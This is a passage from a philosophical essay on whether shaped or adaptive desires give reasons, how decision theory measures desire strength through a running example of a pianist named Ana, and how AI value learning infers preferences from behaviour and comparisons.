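Nussbaum therefore looks at what people have come to accept. She lists central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, bodily integrity and the ability to plan one's own life. She treats a preference as suspect if it leads someone to accept lacking one of these. This test explains why the village women's contentment is troubling and the abandoned opera career isn't. But the test depends on the list, and someone who rejects an item on it can ask why the list should count for more than what the women themselves say.

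In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader counts a person's preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with their basic flourishing, they formed it under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we have grounds to think they would change it if they scrutinised it and lived in better conditions. Khader intends her standard of basic flourishing to be modest enough for people from very different cultures to accept.

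Khader also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may care about her own health as much as anyone. She may have calculated that her husband would throw her out if she asked for more. In that case she is choosing the best option she has, and her preferences may not have adapted at all. One could test this by improving her situation and seeing what she does. For the same reason, Khader recommends that aid workers discuss such preferences with the people who have them instead of simply overriding them.

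Khader's account is more useful for the village women than for Ana. A pianist's life and a life abroad are both compatible with basic flourishing, so neither of Ana's desires is inappropriately adaptive in Khader's sense. This leaves open whether she should give her desire to play less weight because of where it came from.

### In defence of adapting

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that philosophers have been too suspicious of adaptation, and that many preferences formed in response to limited options are rational and worth pursuing. Someone who goes to the only university she can afford and comes to love it has adapted her preferences, but it would be odd to tell her she has no reason to enjoy the place. Wanting only what she can't have would make her unhappy without getting her any closer to it. Bruckner separates acceptable adaptive preferences from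 bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection.

Dale Dorsey takes a more radical view in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), denying that a preference's adaptiveness explains why it should count for less in a theory of what is good or right. A rich woman who has always had plenty to eat might, for example, come to prefer malnutrition on a whim. If malnutrition is bad for one of the village women whatever she prefers, it is presumably bad for the rich woman too. Only the village woman has adapted to deprivation, so the adaptation doesn't seem to explain why malnutrition is bad for either of them.

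Adaptation could still matter in other ways. It gives outsiders a reason to suspect that the village women's contentment doesn't reflect what they would want with clean water available. It may also show that someone has wronged them. Dorsey's argument is compatible with both, because neither implies that a preference loses its weight just because it is adaptive.

### The argument from origins

Ana's worry is broader than adaptive preferences. It could be put like this:

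1. Social forces caused her desire to be a pianist.
2. Those forces don't track what is good for her.
3. So the desire gives her no reason to become a pianist.

The first premise is true but gives the conclusion very little support. Every desire has causes, and for most human desires some of those causes are social. Ana's love for her partner depends on who happened to be at a party, and perhaps on a lifetime of films about people who give up everything for love. Even her wish to have desires that are truly her own probably comes partly from a culture that prizes independence. If social causes stopped a desire from giving reasons, she would have hardly any reasons based on desire.

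The second premise is more important. One way to understand it is to ask whether the forces would have produced a different desire if something else had been good for Ana. Her parents let her brother stop when he was miserable, so they might have let her stop too. If so, her upbringing did respond to how the piano suited her. If they would have kept her at it however much she hated it, her upbringing was much less responsive to her good.

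But nobody can say whether a process tracks what is good for Ana without some idea of what is good for her. An objectivist can point to the worth of the music, Ana's talent and how much Ana enjoys playing. Once the career can be judged directly on these grounds, the origin of Ana's desire for it matters much less. If a horoscope persuades someone to see a doctor, and the doctor finds a tumour, the patient has an excellent reason to have it treated, even though horoscopes don't track anyone's health.

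A subjectivist can reject the inference, because she thinks Ana's desire doesn't have to be a response to some independent good. Suppose a bar serves free salted peanuts to sell more beer. A customer made thirsty by the peanuts has just as much reason to drink as she would if she had become thirsty on a walk. An objectivist could reply that her reason comes from the discomfort of thirst, but a subjectivist will say that ordinary desires involving no discomfort also give just as much reason however they were caused.

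Arguments from origins may be a greater problem for objectivists than for subjectivists. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that evolution strongly influenced what human beings value, and that it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If values are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to the right ones. Subjectivists do not face this problem, because they do not think values are independent of our attitudes. Objectivists have proposed several replies.

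So the argument doesn't show that Ana's desire gives her no reason. More plausibly, it shows that always having wanted to be a pianist is weaker evidence that the life suits her than she may have thought, because she now has another explanation of why she has always wanted it. She can look for better evidence, such as whether she still enjoys learning a new piece when nobody is listening.

### Tests for a shaped desire

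Many people will feel that some upbringings do undermine a desire, and that a theory should specify which ones. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, moves wherever he likes, and is proud to do so because she believes it is her proper role. Suppose Ruth is such a wife, and her parents raised her to be one. A good test should probably explain why her desire to serve seems more suspect than Ana's desire to play.

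One test is whether a person still endorses her desire once she learns how she acquired it. John Christman proposes a version of this test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He counts a desire as autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational and free of self-deception. If Ana winces at the story about volleyball but is grateful for the rest, her desire passes.

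Unfortunately, Ruth's desire may pass as well. She may already know that her parents brought her up to serve a husband, and she may plan to bring up her own daughters the same way. Like the man in Arneson's example who learned a feud from his grandfather, she may see the desire as part of who she is. We can't dismiss her approval of the desire just because her upbringing taught her to approve of it. Ana's upbringing also taught her to admire musicians, and nobody can assess their desires from a standpoint independent of their upbringing.

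Ana and Ruth may still differ in how freely they can reflect. When Ana asked at fourteen why she had to practise, her parents argued with her, while Ruth's parents told her that a good girl doesn't ask. An upbringing that makes questions feel shameful weakens the ability to reflect, which the endorsement test relies on, so Ruth's endorsement is weaker evidence than Ana's. It is still some evidence, because many people who grew up in strict homes later question how they were raised.

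Another test is whether the person had real alternatives when she formed the desire. Elster thought that if someone is free to do otherwise, necessity can't explain why she wants what she does. Ana had almost no alternatives at six, but six-year-olds rarely do, so it seems more reasonable to ask whether she could have stopped later. Suppose that at eighteen she had a place to study biology, and that her parents would have been disappointed if she took it but would have paid for it. If she chose the conservatoire anyway, her desire had some chance to give way to an alternative. Ruth's never had that chance, because she left school at fifteen and married at nineteen with no money of her own.

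This test separates the two women better than endorsement does, but a lack of alternatives isn't decisive either. A fox who can't reach the grapes may never have liked grapes. Similarly, Ruth might have chosen a domestic life even if she could have become an engineer, and we can't tell whether she would have just from knowing that engineering was closed to her. We can use the test to decide when to be suspicious, but we would learn more by giving Ruth alternatives now.

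The last test, non-domination, is whether someone formed her desires while another person dominated her. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says roughly that one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account. All children live under their parents' power, so the question has to be whether anything made the parents answerable to the child's interests. Ana's parents seem to have cared whether she was happy, though her case would look worse if they had stopped speaking to her whenever she skipped practice. Ruth's father and then her husband could overrule her about anything, and both benefited from her not minding.

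Domination plainly wrongs people, but the desires it produces can still give them good reasons to act. Some Russian landowners made their serfs train and play in private orchestras for the landowners' entertainment. A serf violinist who loved music and kept playing after he was freed surely had as much reason to play as anyone else. If Ruth's desire should count for less than his, this is probably because of what she desires. He wants to play music, which he can enjoy as a free man, while she wants to have no say in her own life. Nussbaum and Khader, too, would look for the difference in the content of the desires.

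Ana should apply the tests to both her desire to play and her desire to move. People tend to investigate the origins of desires they half want to give up, and she has heard much more about her parents than about her partner. If her partner has threatened to leave without her, she may have had fewer real alternatives this past year than she had at eighteen. She might still endorse either desire after thinking about where it came from.

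## How decision theory represents desires

If Ana has looked into where her two desires came from and still has both, she might now try to put numbers on their strengths. In Schroeder's example of the routes home and Bostrom's example of the coloured walls, desires had numerical strengths, but neither example included a way to measure them. Decision theorists measure these strengths by starting from a person's preferences between gambles.

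### The representation theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the method in 1944, building on an idea that Frank Ramsey had in 1926. They considered preferences over lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states their theorem with four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
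- *Transitivity.* If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, she likes some lottery between A and C exactly as much as B.
- *Independence.* If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third outcome.

According to the theorem, her preferences meet these conditions if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

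EU = Σ *p*ₖ × *u*(*O*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of outcome *O*ₖ. To find Ana's utility function, we fix two points on the scale. On a calm afternoon, she ranks a successful concert career highest and gives it a utility of 1. Her worst outcome is to stay, lose her partner and fail as a pianist, and she gives it 0. A friend asks how good her chance of the career would have to be before she would risk the worst outcome for it instead of moving. She says she is indifferent at 70%. Moving then has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

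If she thinks staying gives her an 80% chance of the career, staying has an expected utility of 0.8 and she should stay. If she thinks the chance is only 60%, she should move.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function *u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* positive, represents the same preferences. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, Ana's worst outcome gets 1, moving gets 3.8 and the career gets 5. The career's score was about 1.43 times that of moving on the first scale, but is about 1.32 times on the second, so saying that she wants the career 1.43 times as much is meaningless. Ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the difference between the career and moving is three-sevenths of the difference between moving and the worst outcome.

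A few days later, after an argument with her mother, Ana badly wants to leave. When her friend repeats the question, she would now need a 90% chance of the career to take the gamble. The utility she assigns to moving has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. If her real chance of a career is 80%, she should stay if moving has a utility of 0.7, but go if it has a utility of 0.9.

The theorem doesn't determine which number to use. It is about the preferences a person has at one time, and Ana's preferences could meet all four conditions on both occasions. She could average the two numbers, as Pettigrew would average the values of her different selves, but she would have to get the weights from outside the theorem.

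The economist Harsanyi would narrow the choice a little. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines utility for questions of welfare and ethics by a person's informed preferences, and excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. If Ana said 90% only because she wrongly thought her mother had disowned her, Harsanyi could disregard that answer. But if she knew the same facts on both occasions, her informed preferences may simply have changed. He also counts only present preferences, so her twenty-four years at the piano would give the earlier answer no extra weight.

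### Whether utility measures strength of desire

Whether 0.7 and 0.9 are strengths of Ana's desire to move depends on what utility is. Jeremy Bentham's followers thought of it as a quantity of happiness, as did the economist William Stanley Jevons in 1871. Harsanyi objects that people want things besides their own experiences. For example, Ana wants to play well, not just to believe that she does. Harsanyi also reports that economists since Vilfredo Pareto have mostly treated utility as a convenient way to represent preferences, and that they could in principle do without it.

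If utility only represents preferences, the career has more utility for Ana because she prefers it, not the other way around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this view formalism and contrasts it with psychological realism, the view that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire or how good an outcome seems. Some realists add that preferences aren't the only evidence of utility, since a person might also be able to introspect it.

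The main difficulty for realists is that Ana's answer may depend on her attitude to risk as well as on how much she wants each outcome. She may have said 70% because she hates gambling with her life. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers a theory that separates the two. For a gamble between a better and a worse outcome, her rule is:

value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

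Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* describes how much weight the person gives to that probability. If Ana is cautious and *r*(*p*) = *p*², her indifference at 70% means that moving has a utility of 0.7² = 0.49. Her answer therefore fits two very different descriptions. In one, she wants to move nearly as much as she wants the career. In the other, moving is only about halfway up her scale, but she is cautious. Anyone who wants to know how strong Ana's desires are has to choose between these descriptions, though a formalist doesn't.

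Decision theory also assigns utilities to whole outcomes, whereas people usually ask how strong particular desires are. The 0.7 covers her partner, the new city, the distance from her parents and the lost career. A proportionalist who wants to weigh her desire for her partner against her desire to play can't work out the strength of either from this number.

The number also doesn't correspond neatly to any of Burdman's dimensions. Felt intensity may have affected Ana's answer after the argument, and her considered judgement probably affected the earlier one. Persistence has no direct influence, because the friend asks only what she prefers now. A lifelong desire can still appear in the outcomes she compares, if those outcomes are whole lives. This is harder in the models common in AI research, which often give each moment a reward and add the rewards up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*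 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such sums can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, or for a life to make sense as a story, unless the description of each moment already includes the relevant history.

Ana may have two desires, each with its own strength, and prefer the career because her desire for it is stronger. Or her preference may be basic, and talk of strengths may just be a way of summarising it. In *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), Armin Schulz argues that the structure of rational choice theory can't settle which is true. That seems right, since one can calculate preferences from utilities and, given the theorem, utilities from preferences.

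He thinks computational efficiency can't settle it either. A mind with ten options would need to store only ten desire strengths, compared with forty-five pairwise comparisons, but it could also store its preferences as a single ranked list. If comparisons are basic, Ana can't discover her preference by first finding out how strong each desire is, and there may be no fact about which desire is stronger until she compares the two lives.

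### Desires that nothing could outweigh

People sometimes say that no gain could make up for losing what they have always wanted. If they mean this literally, their preferences violate continuity. Suppose Ana were more single-minded and faced three outcomes. In A she can never play again, in B she plays and lives in a cramped flat, and in C she plays and lives in a beautiful one. She prefers C to B and B to A. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B. No such lottery exists, because she prefers B to any lottery with a chance of A, however small, and a lottery with no chance of A gives her C, which she prefers to B.

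Lexicographic utility can model this by giving each outcome a list of numbers in order of priority. The first could be 1 if she plays and 0 if she doesn't, and the second could measure comfort. She compares expected values of the first number and looks at the second only to break ties. A lottery with probability *p* of A has an expected first number of 1 − *p*, which is below 1 however small *p* is, so she always prefers B.

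Another approach is to give playing infinite utility. With ordinary infinity, this has the absurd result that a 90% chance of playing is no better than a 1% chance, because both have infinite expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore use hyperreal or surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. If the utility of playing is an infinite hyperreal number ω, the 90% chance is better because 0.9ω is greater than 0.01ω.

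These models are coherent, but they describe hardly anyone. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory notes that many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. The single-minded Ana couldn't cross the street to collect the keys to the beautiful flat, since a car might injure her hands. If she does cross, her desire to play probably has a very large but finite weight. Suppose she would accept up to a one-in-a-million risk of never playing again to get the better flat. If A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1, then B has a utility of 0.999999, which satisfies continuity.

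Small risks add up, which is a problem if she says she ignores tiny risks but would never accept a serious one. Some decision theorists do propose treating very small probabilities as zero. But if she ignores a one-in-a-million risk on each of 10,000 crossings, she has accepted a total risk of about 1%, which she would have refused if offered it all at once.

### Lives that a person can't compare

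The actual Ana is willing to consider giving up the piano, so continuity isn't her problem. But her preferences may violate completeness, because she may neither prefer one of the two lives to the other nor be indifferent between them.

If preferences were just choices, as Samuelson proposed, this couldn't happen, because she will either get on the plane or not. But if they are evaluations, as Hausman argues, she may not have reached one yet. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require her to have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill in the missing preferences without becoming inconsistent.

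Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory for such people. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the conditions, even as an ideal. In his version, if someone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean that she prefers it, so someone who saw only the numbers might think Ana had a preference when she had none. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the person's preferences.

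Later theorists have used whole sets of utility functions. On this approach, a person prefers one option to another only if every function in her set ranks it higher. Ana's set might contain these two:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Pianist's life | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Life abroad | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Life abroad with a better flat | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Office job in her home town | 0.2 | 0.3 |

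Both functions rank the office job last and rank life abroad higher with a better flat. They rank the pianist's life and life abroad in opposite orders, so she has no preference between them. She still has none when life abroad includes the better flat. If the two lives were tied, the better flat would make her prefer life abroad, so they aren't tied, just as the earthquake donor's two desires weren't.

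Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI researchers use models that allow for such gaps, and cite experiments in which people seem to have incomplete preferences. Besides lists of numbers, they mention interval-valued utilities, which give each option a range, but these can miss preferences that a person does have. Suppose living abroad has a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for Ana, and living abroad with the better flat has a range of 0.75 to 0.95. If she prefers one option to another only when its range lies entirely above the other's, the model wrongly implies that she has no preference between these two, because their ranges overlap.

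Critics argue that incomplete preferences can leave people worse off. Ana could plan on life abroad with the better flat, switch to the pianist's life because she doesn't prefer either, and then switch again to life abroad without the better flat. Neither switch goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse option than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option that she ranks below one she has already given up. She has to remember her earlier options, but that seems a small burden compared with having to invent a ranking she doesn't have.

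### Whether the theory is neutral about ends

Makins (2025) notes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers usually treat decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, which takes people's ends as given. John Broome uses the term "moderate Humeanism" for the position that preferences must be consistent but no one has to want any particular thing. He argues in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that this position is unstable.

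His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem to be circular, which would violate transitivity. A trader could apparently exploit him by offering him each option in turn for a small fee, until he was back where he began with less money.

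Maurice can reply that he has four options, not three. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another, because only the second is cowardly. If those are different outcomes, his preferences are not circular.

But anyone with circular preferences can say the same. If outcomes count as different whenever the person turned down something different, her choices between pairs of options can never violate transitivity. For transitivity to constrain her choices, we need a rule about which differences count. Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This is a claim about what people may rationally care about, so a moderate Humean can't accept it.

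The same difficulty affects the best-known objection to independence, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires that 0.34*u*($2,400) be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires the opposite.

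But perhaps winning nothing is worse in L₁, because the person could have had $2,400 for certain and would regret passing it up. Suppose *u*($0) is 0, *u*($2,400) is 0.96 and *u*($2,500) is 1. If winning nothing with regret has a utility below −0.36, both preferences fit expected utility theory. Whether she violates independence then depends on whether winning nothing with regret counts as a different outcome from winning nothing without it.

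A Humean could distinguish outcomes by what people care about, so that the two ways of staying at home differ for Maurice if he minds being a coward, but not otherwise. Broome points out that Maurice can never choose between these two outcomes, because he can't choose which trip he will have turned down. So no choice of his could reveal whether he prefers one to the other. This makes the reply useless to people who treat preferences as summaries of choices. Someone who treats them as mental states can ask Maurice whether he would be ashamed, which seems a good way to find out.

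Even so, the Humean can show that Maurice is inconsistent only after finding out what he cares about, and she must accept whatever he sincerely reports. If he minds missing a trip only when its name has an even number of letters, she must accept that too. Broome's argument may not refute a Humean who is happy with this result, but it shows that consistency requires much less than it first appears to. It also matters for Ana's 70%, which depends on whether she had in mind failing as a pianist after turning down her partner or failing with no one to turn down, since the first may be worse for her.

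### Deriving preferences from motivating properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List go behind preferences in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013). In their model, each option has certain properties, and at any time only some properties motivate the agent. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers one option to another when the motivating properties of the first outrank those of the second. If P(*x*) is the set of *x*'s properties and M is the set that motivates her:

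*x* is at least as good as *y* for her if and only if P(*x*) ∩ M ≥ P(*y*) ∩ M

Dietrich and List show that an agent's preferences have this form when they meet two conditions, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties could motivate her. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, her preference between two options must not change when a property that both lack starts to motivate her.

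The model neatly describes Ana's change of mind as a change in what motivates her, while her weighing relation stays the same. Suppose that the pianist's life offers music, while life abroad offers her partner and an escape from her parents' expectations. She ranks music above her partner alone, but ranks her partner and the escape together above music. On a calm afternoon the escape doesn't motivate her, so she prefers to stay, but after the argument with her mother it does, so she prefers to go.

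This turns the question of which preference to follow into the question of whether escaping her parents' expectations *should* motivate her. That is progress because it gives her something definite to think about, but the model doesn't answer this new question. The model is also compatible with both subjectivism and objectivism, since music might motivate her just because she wants it or because she sees that it is worth wanting.

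Dietrich and List's model has a weakness like the one Broome found in transitivity. If "being this very option" can count as a property, the model can fit any ranking, so it explains nothing unless they limit which properties count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar model for AI systems that learn what people want. A person first evaluates her options by several standards, then tries to combine the results into one ranking, and then decides. The second step can fail, so the model allows for choices like Ana's. They argue that it is hard to predict what someone would want in a new situation from her preferences alone. If Ana chose to stay, an observer who knew only that would struggle to predict whether she would accept an offer from an orchestra in her partner's city. If he also knew that she had stayed for the music, he would expect her to be delighted by the offer.

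### Desire as belief about the good

Perhaps music motivates Ana because she believes it is good. On a strong version of this idea, desiring something is the same as believing that it is good, and the strength of Ana's desire is how confident she is that it is good. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel that this thesis conflicts with decision theory.

Let M be the proposition that Ana moves and G the proposition that her moving would be good. To keep things simple, assume that goodness is all or nothing, though Lewis also considered degrees. The thesis is then that the value she gives to M always equals her probability for G. The core of the 1996 argument goes as follows:

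1. Ana evaluates M by supposing that it is true. So learning that M is true shouldn't change the value she gives it.
2. By the thesis, learning M therefore shouldn't change her probability for G. In other words, *P*(G) = *P*(G | M).
3. This has to remain true whatever else she learns. But some evidence makes it false.

Suppose that *P*(M) = 0.5, *P*(G) = 0.6 and the two are independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.3. The probability that at least one is true is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one is true. Her probability for G rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, but her probability for G given M is still 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, because M implies what the friend told her. The thesis requires the two probabilities to be equal, so it fails.

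Lewis took this to support Hume's separation of desire from belief. In one of several replies defending the thesis, Huw Price (1989) suggested that the value of M should instead equal *P*(G | M), which is 0.6 both before and after the friend speaks. This is a natural amendment, because Ana wants to know whether moving would be good if she did it.

Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit suggested in 2004 that "moving would be good" may express different propositions depending on the thinker's state of mind. If so, Ana is considering a different proposition once the friend has spoken, and the two probabilities needn't match. This reply seems to suit a subjectivist better than someone who hoped to tie desires to facts about value that don't depend on anyone's mind.

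In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reject the first step. In Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the value of a proposition is roughly how welcome it would be as news. Once Ana is certain that she will move, that proposition is no longer news, so its value does change. They also show that, even without that step, every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness fails. But versions with more levels are consistent if, as Hájek and Pettit thought, the content of claims about value can shift.

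So Lewis's result rules out the simplest form of the thesis, but not every attempt to connect desires with beliefs about value. A consistent version could still be false of people like Stocker's depressed man, who wants what he believes is bad. If some version were true, Ana's 0.7 and 0.9 would be two estimates of how good moving would be. She could then look for evidence about which was more accurate, as she would with two conflicting weather forecasts.

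## Inferring desires from what people do and say

A patient friend could estimate Ana's utilities by asking her about gambles. But most systems that learn what people want have to work from records of what people did or which of two things they picked. Value learning means building an AI system that infers people's desires from such evidence and acts on the result.

### Working backwards from behaviour

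In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each act in each situation, and the system learns to act so that its scores add up to as much as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version, which works roughly like this:

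1. A researcher lists the situations a person can be in, the acts open to her, and the chance that each act leads to each new situation.
2. The researcher describes the acts by their features, such as an hour of music or an evening with a partner, and guesses a weight for each feature.
3. A program calculates how good each act is under those weights, including what it is likely to lead to later.
4. It turns these values into a probability of choosing each act.
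5. It compares how much of each feature this imaginary person would get with how much the real person gets, and raises the weights of the features that it has underestimated.

The program repeats the last three steps until its predictions match what the person does. Suppose Ana either practises music or calls her partner each evening. If music and her partner have the same weight, the program predicts that she will practise half the time. If she practises on 80% of evenings, the program raises the weight on music until it predicts 80%.

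In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-back sample. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Inferring what people want is useful in new situations, where copying what they do is little help. Economists estimate preferences from behaviour for the same reason. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little data on how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Economists used Danish drivers' current behaviour to estimate what they want, then used those estimates to predict the effects of other tax rates.

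### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually ask people to judge which of two answers to the same question is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some newer methods learn from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

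*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. The sample covers work from 2016 to 2024 that cites at least one of four well-known papers, so it may under-represent research in other traditions. Smart and colleagues also describe a move towards having other AI models make the preference comparisons, which takes the data further from what any person wants.

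### A strong desire or a steady hand

Both methods need a rule that connects what people want to what they pick. The usual rule is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

Here *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the utilities of the two options, and *b* measures how consistently the person picks what she prefers. If *b* is 0, she picks at random. As *b* grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the higher utility.

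Suppose the utility gap between practising and calling is 2 and *b* is 1. The rule predicts that Ana practises on about 88% of evenings, since 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The prediction is the same if the gap is 1 and *b* is 2, because it depends only on the product of the two. A learner who sees only her choices therefore can't tell whether she has a strong desire that she follows erratically or a weaker one that she follows reliably.

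This is less of a problem when we compare choices by one person whose consistency stays the same. If Ana picks the concert career over an office job 88% of the time, and over teaching 73% of the time, the products are 2 and 1. The gap between the career and the office job is then twice the gap between the career and teaching, whatever *b* is. But the comparison fails if she is more careful about one choice than the other. If an argument with her mother changed both her desires and her consistency, an observer couldn't tell from her choices how much of the change came from each.

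The rule is even less informative when Ana picks each option half the time. She might be indifferent, or she might have a clear preference but be paying no attention. She might also be unable to compare the two, which the rule cannot represent.

Researchers also don't all agree on what the randomness is. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them at the time, and that their choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that matters. On this view, if Ana skips practice on 12% of evenings, perhaps her wrist is sore on those evenings. Some machine learning researchers would treat skipping practice on those evenings as a mistake. The equations can be identical, but someone who wants to help Ana would leave her alone if skipping was best for her and encourage her to practise more if it was a mistake.

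The rule also assumes that mistakes are random, but many are systematic. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may take heroin every day. A learner using this rule would infer that she strongly prefers taking it, and each additional day of observation would increase the learner's confidence.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

It seems natural to respond by learning people's weaknesses along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is harder than it sounds. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her goals into behaviour, including all her biases. Suppose that a learner already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation. Her behaviour still fits all of these descriptions:

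- She wants to be a pianist and plans fairly well, with some ordinary lapses.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever her goals were.
- She hates everything about being a pianist, and reliably does what she least wants to do.

For any reward function, some planner turns it into Ana's behaviour. The proof is trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward function and simply output her behaviour. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because all these pairs of planner and reward function match everything she would ever do. An earlier theorem also implies that, whatever policy a learner follows on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

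More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together. Any such program must be able to produce Ana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The hypothesis that she wants whatever she does adds only a line or two to that program, but the sensible hypothesis must also specify which of her acts are lapses and how bad they are. The hypothesis that she hates the piano and plans perversely is the sensible hypothesis with two minus signs added, so it is about equally simple.

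These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible hypothesis was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't prove that the sensible hypothesis is longer, but they support the claim with evidence that people's judgements about rationality depend on a lot of extra information. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about whether the common answer to Allais's problem is a mistake. Even if they were wrong about the length, simplicity would fail as a test because it couldn't distinguish Ana from her perverse double.

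They compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison doesn't seem quite right, since what Ana wants is a fact about her psychology. It fits the planner better, because calling something she did a lapse implies that she should have done something else, given her goals, and we can't infer that from her behaviour.

People do manage to work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually get some of what they want. Another might be that when someone says she regrets an act, it was probably a mistake. A learner can't avoid such assumptions by asking Ana directly, because speaking is also behaviour, and her perverse double would lie.

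The choice of assumptions affects what a learner infers about lifelong desires. If Ana gets on the plane, one learner might infer that she has lapsed from her aim of twenty-four years, while another, with the same record of what she did, might infer that she has finally stopped giving in to her parents. Programmers could give a learner a list of known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list may leave out important ones. They also discuss a proposal to learn people's biases from data, but this still requires some limit on what a bias can be.

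### What better assumptions can settle

A learner can't work out Ana's reward function from her behaviour, even if it has been told that she follows the choice rule, how consistent she is, what she believes about the consequences of her acts, and how much she discounts the future.

Say that today she can either have dinner with her partner or practise for a concert. If she practises, then tomorrow she can give the concert or cancel it. She values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today. Here are two possible accounts of what she wants:

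| Act | She wants to perform | She wants to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner today | 6 | 6 |
| Practise today | 0 | 9 |
| Give the concert tomorrow | 10 | 0 |
| Cancel the concert tomorrow | 0 | −10 |

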